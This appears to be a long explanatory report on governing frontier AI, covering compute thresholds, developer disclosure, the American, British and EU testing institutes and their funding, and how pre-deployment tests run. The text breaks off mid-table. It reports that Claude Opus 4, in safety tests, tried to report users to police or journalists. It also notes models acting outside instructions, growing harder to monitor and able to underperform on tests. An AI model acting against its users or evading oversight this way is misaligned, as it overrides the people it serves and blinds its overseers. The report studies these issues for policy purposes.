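# Governing Advanced AI: Government Capacity, Developer Transparency and Accountability, and Disaster Preparedness

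## Why governments know too little about advanced AI, and the three priorities proposed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model learns patterns from enormous amounts of text, code, images or sound, and the same model can then draft contracts, write software, look for security flaws or answer questions about virology. Other companies build products on top of it, and their customers may not know which model they are using. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, five from American companies and three from Chinese ones.

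A few private companies know far more about frontier AI models than any government does. Public oversight of these models is new, and three priorities that respond to this gap recur in recent proposals. The first is for governments to build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, which means staff, money, computing power, access to models and legal authority. The second is for developers to disclose what they know about their models and be accountable for them. The third is for governments to prepare for large-scale failures.

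### Who builds frontier models

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than most organisations can buy or rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five leading developers in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
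| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because Epoch AI, a research group, had to piece the numbers together from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates. Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over time.

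Governments have little of their own to compare with this. The United States has 74.4% of the world's AI computing power, and private companies own almost 94% of that, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so independent scientists cannot afford to repeat the work and check it.

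### The compute threshold

Lawmakers most often define which models a rule covers by "training compute", the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. State laws in the US set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

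A rule of thumb gives the figure for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 reflects the work per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction, then about four more operations while the training procedure works out how to correct it. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count. With 1 trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the sum is

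6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

which is just over the American line. The same model would have crossed the European one after 1.7 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, falls between the two. Epoch AI estimates its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which by the same formula implies roughly 15.6 trillion tokens.

Outsiders often cannot calculate a model's training compute directly, because developers do not publish the inputs. Through mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. For several of these models, the researchers estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tried it on models of known size. They guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so a reader of public documents could not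 tell whether a 10^26 threshold covered it.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. That year, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Compute is a practical legal test because developers can estimate it before training begins and data centre operators could in principle confirm it. It is a much poorer measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues point out that language, image and video models use very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, and that compute does not show how many people use a model or for what. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question,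 which the training total leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore use compute, if at all, as a simple first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny.

The AI Act allows something like that. Regulators can also consider test results and numbers of users, and a scientific panel can flag a model that falls below the threshold. The American state laws instead reserved their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since a small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did.

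### What the companies know

AI developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers' average scores for openness were 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on their models' effects once in use.

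Companies also run internal models stronger than any they sell. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, warn that developers may not disclose what those models can do. They suggest that the US president survey the companies every quarter under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government question firms about the nation's industrial base.

The discovery of flaws in internet encryption in 2026 illustrates how the government currently learns about what advanced AI can do. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms, neither of which affected systems in use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that researchers at the two companies later separately found weaknesses in the encryption that protects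 the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, and on December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly warned of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both companies said there was no immediate danger to the public, and they are withholding their methods. The government learned of the weaknesses only because the two companies went looking, understood what they had found and reported it.

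Governments can't always count on developers to disclose risks voluntarily, because disclosure can leave a company worse off than silence. Egan and colleagues describe how Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, in safety tests, often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found that several rival models sometimes did the same, but their developers had not disclosed it. One developer reportedly received legal advice against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear risk assessments, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

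Even full disclosure would not tell governments everything they want to know, because developers do not know some of it themselves. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

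Policymakers who act now, with little evidence, may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that arrives before it. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is made worse by the fact that models improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years.

Both sides of the debate cite precedents. In early 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed a letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and Egan and colleagues argue that heeding it would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs. Bommasani and colleagues cite climate change, for which a British government review estimated the long-run cost of inaction at 5% of GDP a year or more and the cost of action at about 1%. Neither precedent does much to settle the debate,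 because nobody can say what a pause in 2023 would have prevented, and climate scientists had physical models of a kind that AI risk researchers still lack.

California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models. Its answer to the dilemma is "trust but verify". Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to publish information about their systems and has it independently checked. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers get legal protection, and developers report harmful events after release. A government that adopts policies like these gathers evidence while it waits.

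The case for the "verify" half is mostly historical. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was, and tobacco companies suppressed research on their own products. Bommasani and colleagues cite these cases because the public had no independent way to find out what the companies knew, and they say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

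California put part of this into law in 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the law a critical first step but says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks policymakers for more reporting by frontier developers, which researchers could use in their own work.

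Some scholars object that all this amounts to "transparency washing", in which companies publish and nothing changes. Bommasani and colleagues reply that journalists, academics and campaigners can use public disclosures, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use them. I think the objection is stronger if *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of studies, is right that compliance risks becoming symbolic paperwork where companies lack the organisational capacity to act on it.

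### Three priorities that depend on each other

Governments need information from developers and the expertise to assess it. An official who knows neither virology nor how easily a model can underperform on a test can learn little from a developer's account of how much its model could help someone make a pathogen. Government experts have little to assess if developers will not give them access or information. An emergency plan depends on both information and expertise, because someone has to notice the danger and recognise it. It also needs an official with the legal authority to act.

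Egan and colleagues built their November 2025 proposal around links of this kind. They want the US government to develop three capacities:

- "Situational awareness" is the ability to detect new AI abilities and risks and to understand what they mean for national security.
- "Policy agility" is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk materialises.
- "Incident response" is the ability to contain a serious AI incident and learn from it.

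Awareness helps officials decide which rules to revise and which emergencies to rehearse, flexible rules give responders a legal basis for acting, and lessons from real incidents correct officials' understanding of the risks. The recommendations are mostly administrative. Egan and colleagues would make CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026), the lead federal agency on AI risks. They also want whistleblower protections, contingency plans, and regular exercises with companies. Developers would keep sharing information voluntarily, while officials drafted a plan to require sharing and testing if that failed. None of the nine main recommendations deals with penalties or liability, so this version covers developer accountability least thoroughly.

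Winter and Bullock (2026) start from law and regulation in *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that some regulation will eventually be necessary. Their argument depends most on a fifth assumption, that competent institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits for certainty will not have these institutions when it needs them, so they conclude that it should avoid heavy regulation now and prepare to regulate later.

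The web version of the essay lists six kinds of measure: reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, information sharing between allied governments, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, testing before release, and security standards to prevent model theft. It does not list emergency response. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear the cost. That seems optimistic for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. Egan and colleagues also expect transparency to become more expensive for developers over time.

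Parts of the agenda can win support from politicians with no particular interest in AI safety. Whittlestone argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* that monitoring by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also helps a government spot useful technology and foreign threats, and that any government has reason to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on its infrastructure.

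### The case against the agenda

Libertarian-minded writers favour what Bullock (2026) describes as "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Frazier and Rozenshtein say the Trump administration took a similar view, that government should hold back until evidence showed existing law to be inadequate, before apparently changing course in spring 2026. This position has considerable merit. Contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that existing regulators could handle some of the harms that incident reports reveal. But the standard of proof is hard to meet because much of the evidence that existing law had failed would be held by the companies, and an injured person who sues has to trace the harm to somebody's decision, often without access to the records.

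Another worry is that new rules will slow innovation. Egan and colleagues cite the European Union as a warning. European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. The AI Act can hardly explain that fall, since its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, though older European rules may have contributed. Egan and colleagues concede that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness. They also note that leaders of early American aviation asked for federal safety rules because they thought the rules would increase public trust in flying.

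New public bodies may also come to serve the companies they oversee, which political scientists call regulatory capture. The conditions for it exist, because CAISSI's access to models has depended on good relations with developers and the pool of experts is small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, is now at OpenAI, and one of their co-authors works for the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. A regulator that hires from such a small pool will need safeguards against capture, though none of this is evidence that it has happened.

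Other critics think the agenda is too modest. They take the precautionary view that governments should restrict frontier development, through moratoriums if necessary, until developers can show that their systems are safe. This argument rests on the same gaps in knowledge as the case for more disclosure. If tests are unreliable and nobody can quantify the risk, more information may not settle the question in time, and companies will keep building stronger models meanwhile. Winter and Bullock answer that strict limits would delay benefits and push development to countries with less oversight, and that a principle based on uncertainty gives little guidance about what to restrict. The last reply is the weakest, because governments could cap training compute without knowing which harm comes first, although a cap would have all the faults of compute as a measure of danger.

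A small version of this dispute followed the encryption discoveries. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they appeared to be continuing the work.

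## The government institutes that test AI: money, staff and independence

The United States, Britain and the European Union each have a public body that studies frontier models. CAISI is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Only the AI Office is a regulator. The American and British institutes test models that developers agree to show them, and they have no power to give companies orders.

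### What an institute needs

Technical staff cost more than governments usually pay. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, reports that US federal salaries for most technical jobs were capped at $195,200 in 2025, and those for senior executives at $250,600. The median software engineer in the AI industry made over $500,000. Recruits from industry also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and ordinary federal hiring is slow. Agencies can already skip many of the hiring rules for AI jobs, but this doesn't raise the pay.

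Some people still take these jobs, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. The US Tech Force, a government programme of one- to two-year technical posts, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest within a month of its announcement, though nobody knows how many of them came from people who could test a frontier model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the aim should be to bring in talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

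The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to pay a third of each Tech Force fellow's salary, at a cost of $50 million, and to let agencies each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay scale. It also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. The reserve would be an inexpensive source of expertise for most government work, but it would create conflicts of interest in model testing, where a reservist might be assessing a product made by their employer or a competitor.

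The institutes also need secure computing. Testers can learn a lot through the interface that customers use, but some tests require the model's parameters, or weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. The cluster would be difficult to secure, so the memo calls for a facility cut off from outside networks and able to withstand hackers working for a foreign state, a standard that no existing data centre meets. Without such a facility, the government could not safely hold the weights, and the memo warns that one would take a long time to build.

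The US military gives some idea of how little computing power the government is starting with. In 2025 its Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work, and the command's chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with so much computing power on classified networks. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s by the end of that year.

Testers sometimes need access to state secrets too. For example, only people with the right clearances can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons design is correct. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, CAISSI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies on classified ones.

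CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. Other agencies can have less access. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed the government. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

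Finally, an institute needs a legal mandate, and CAISI has none from Congress. Its duties come from a June 2025 announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The America First Policy Institute counts 15 tasks for the centre in the plan, ranging from testing Chinese models for political bias to organising hackathons. The plan only recommends these tasks, as the Institute for Progress points out, and a later secretary or president could drop them without Congress's approval.

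### The three institutes compared

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million appropriated; about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget; no directly comparable figure |
| Staff | 20–30 full-time | More than three times CAISSI's | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
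| Main work | Voluntary model tests, security guidance, assessments of foreign models | Voluntary model tests, safety research, advice to other agencies | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

Published figures for the American centre's budget differ mostly in whether they count a loan. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology, and spread it over 2025 and 2026. The loan added $5 million a year, for a total of up to $15 million in each of those two years.

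ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's funding at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, put it at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. These ratios imply similar British budgets, about $80 million and just under $90 million. The $10 million figure is now the better guide to CAISI's funding because the loan period ended with the fiscal year on September 30, 2026.

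The United States compares less well over a longer period. From its founding to early 2026, the centre received $30 million in appropriations, by the America First Policy Institute's count, compared with more than $330 million committed to UK AISI, $39 million to Singapore's institute and $36 million to Canada's. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to need, since testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country.

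British funding appears to have produced results. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISSI's work, because the centre may have shared its findings privately. UK AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

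The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use them against developers of general-purpose models. The Office's headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test those models, because many of its employees draft guidance or handle legal work.

The institutes cooperate to some extent. CAISSI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on research and model testing, and NIST has announced joint work by the two. They and the AI Office also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published practices and open questions on how to measure AI systems. Sharing methods is easier than other kinds of cooperation because every institute benefits from better tests. But CAISSI's remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies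 by foreign governments", which puts it in an awkward position with the AI Office, whose job includes regulating American technology companies.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the centre, but the White House pushed him out four days later. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

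On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI security. The agreements seem to have survived. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still described them in June, and noted that they also cover testing after release.

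The executive order that President Trump signed in early June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release, and put security agencies in charge. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability that the NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop. NIST only has to be consulted, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. A national security memorandum issued at about the same time did not mention the Commerce Department.

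Later that month, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The centre appears to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, but its results had little effect on the decision, according to Transformer. The people who influenced it were those the president listened to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff.

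Accounts differ on when the centre stopped publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times reported in June that officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop while they carried out the executive order. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released it on July 17. Officials probably gave the instruction in June and either allowed exceptions, perhaps for Chinese models, or did not enforce it at once. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only news item on the centre's main page, so it was probably the last public assessment.

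ABC News overstated the change when it reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". In October the centre issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions. It has also published draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do, and is taking comments until February 22, 2027. The centre still publishes advice on how to test models, but no longer publishes its opinions of particular models, especially American ones.

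The name changed in the autumn, after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on the technology and to deal with companies, consumer groups and religious organisations. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers. The Force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead in the technology, and the announcement gave it no testing role.

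Eight days later, CNA reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. CNA also reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, so White House involvement goes back to about the time of Burns's removal. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were now reporting informally to a White House office.

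In November, Trump replaced Cairncross, one of the two supervisors of that arrangement, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Stephen Miller had by then replaced Wiles, to whom the Super Intelligence Force was supposed to report.

### What a larger centre would cost

Nearly everyone who has estimated the cost of the centre's work thinks it needs more money. They disagree about how much, partly because they have different tasks in mind for it.

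The Institute for Progress estimated how many people each task in the AI Action Plan would take, at about $350,000 per person including overheads. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, running tests and monitoring the field $13.7 million, outreach and international standards $10.2 million, and bringing in outside expertise $3.5 million. Together these cost $52 million, enough for about 150 people. Managers, support staff, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. A "limited" version at $26 million could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, but would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or other countries.

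The Federation of American Scientists described a more ambitious plan, with 80 to 150 technical staff, a secure computing facility and a director who could take warnings straight to the president. It would cost $67–155 million a year to run and another $155–275 million to set up. Secure computing accounts for most of the cost difference between the two plans. The Institute for Progress allows only 8% of its staffing and overhead costs for computing, or a little under $6 million a year, which would not pay for a building that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. The federation's timetable had the enlarged centre fully working by early 2027, which the government is far from meeting.

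The main bill in Congress is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. House rules barred the committee from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was $20 million for the centre, according to Transformer. In July the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full House. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

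A second, much broader bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for the centre. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated a draft but had not introduced it by July. Most Democrats disliked the draft because it would override many state AI laws, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

| Proposal | Money per year |
|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
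| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, "limited" centre | $26 million |
| President's budget request, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" centre | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million |

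The figures in both bills are authorisations, which set out what Congress may spend. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised. The administration can find smaller sums without going through Congress, because NIST can move money between its laboratories and the Commerce Department has a reserve fund for one-off expenses.

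The larger proposals are not independent estimates, so their similarity doesn't show that the right amount is near $90 million. Britain spends roughly that much, and the Institute for Progress checked its staffing estimates against UK AISI's. Obernolte admitted to the committee that nobody yet knows exactly how much the centre needs.

The America First Policy Institute makes a different argument for the money, that it would help the government anticipate developments in AI. It says a small office could have predicted much of what happened in the past few years by extrapolating trends. Researchers had worked out by 2020 that language models improve predictably with more computing power, and by 2022 the growth of computing pointed to today's electricity shortages. A government that had noticed could have started approving power plants earlier. The institute wants CAISSI and the State Department's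 Bureau of Emerging Threats to do this kind of forecasting full time.

The argument benefits from hindsight, since its examples are trends that continued. Hiring a few analysts is still a reasonable bet, because they cost very little compared with a power shortage. But foresight did not help much with the hacking abilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the Institute for Progress, the government had over a year of warning and was still largely unprepared. In the days after release, the White House put together a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting. Forecasters would be more useful if some office were also responsible for acting on their predictions.

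### Where the centre should sit

Housing AI testing in the Commerce Department has some advantages. The department is civilian, developers already know the staff, and the centre was able to share its findings with the public and outside researchers. But the department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, so it may not welcome a test that delays an important product. NIST also has modest standing within government, as the June executive order showed.

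Obernolte's bill would leave the centre in NIST for now and commission a study of moving it to another Commerce office or making it a standalone agency within the department. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST, keep it in Commerce and have it license private auditors of AI companies. A standalone agency could ask Congress for its own budget and would not have to compete with NIST's laboratories for money. But it would be small and new, and would have few allies to defend it against cuts.

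Some lawmakers have discussed the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have the weapons expertise, classified facilities and computing power that CAISSI most lacks. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons and employ experts in chemical, biological and radiological threats. The department's laboratories also own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. They seem the best place for tests involving weapons. But the public would probably learn less from a weapons laboratory than from NIST, and the department has commercial ties of its own, including a planned AI data centre with Nvidia and Oracle. One sensible division would leave general testing and publication with CAISSI and send classified work to the laboratories, which is roughly what the centre's remit already provides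 for.

OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISI and argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. It may well be right, but it would also benefit, because security officials would be more likely than NIST's scientists to delay a release. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing could slow releases whoever runs it.

Supporters of moving the centre closer to the White House argue that decisions are made there and that the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Tests are not much use if the results never reach the people deciding whether to block a model, and June's export controls suggest that this was happening. Critics told ABC News that they feared officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but the fear of suppression is better supported, because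 White House officials had already stopped the assessments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the national cyber director's office also declined to release key documents about the testing scheme as a whole, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

All of this happened while the centre formally belonged to the Commerce Department, so placing an institute outside the White House does not protect it much. Bodies close to political leaders can still have their findings made public. UK AISI's senior staff include an adviser to the prime minister, and developers still publish what the institute finds. American car safety regulators belong to a cabinet department and routinely publish crash-test results.

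The America First Policy Institute wants a law establishing the centre, partly because this would make the centre harder to abolish. The institute worries that a future administration might impose diversity programmes on the centre, though the interference in 2026 came from the administration it supports. A statute alone would not stop a president from firing the director in the first week or withholding test results. To prevent that, Congress would have to include some protection for the director and a duty to publish results, with exceptions for dangerous details. The Federation of American Scientists suggests annual reports to Congress and a review after three years by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, not the president.

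## How a government tests a frontier model, and what a test can show

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before public release. Companies take part voluntarily, so the process begins with an agreement about access.

### From the agreement to the result

The American agreements go back to August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would get each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI follow the same pattern and provide for related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump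 administration's AI Action Plan. No other part of the federal government is legally required to heed the results, as Transformer points out.

The company then gives testers a version of the model (a "checkpoint"), which may differ from the one customers get because the model is still changing before release. The company and the testers also have to agree on which safeguards stay on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that screen what goes in and comes out. Testers ask the company to turn the filters off when they want to know what the model can do, because a blocked answer would hide the ability, and leave them on when they want to know how well the safeguards work.

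In its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used American models with their filters off to compare abilities and the versions available to the public to compare safeguards. It did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, so the ability scores may be somewhat low.

Testers don't need an agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. CAISSI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

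The testers then choose which threats to test for. Hacking is the easiest, since a computer can check whether an attack worked and the target can be simulated. Biological weapons are much harder, because nobody can responsibly find out whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A test like that can find a weak safeguard, but it can't establish that the model would be of real use to someone building a weapon.

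To assess the risk of losing control of a model, testers check whether it acts outside its instructions and whether an overseer would notice. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that both models' actions and the reasoning they write down as they work are becoming harder to monitor.

The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by giving it tools, writing suitable instructions and setting a token budget. Small choices can change the score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. UK AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens on one set of hacking tasks to compare new results with old ones, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without this cap, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot measure the limits of their ability, because its longest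 task would take a human expert only 12 hours.

The simplest score is the share of attempts that succeed. Testers may also count how many steps of a longer task the model completes, which separates a near success from an immediate failure. To combine results from different tests, CAISSI uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from the design of school exams. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISSI's scale, 400 points mean a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task:

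ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

Developers usually get the results first so they can fix weaknesses before release. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and defence science agencies also work closely with the institute, according to a UK government factsheet. The public learns only what the institute or the company chooses to publish.

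### Zero Energy

Britain's hardest published hacking test, Zero Energy, is a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that models try to break into. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and they chose not to plant a way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

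The models had to take administrative control of the research systems. They received that goal and no login details, and worked without human help.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
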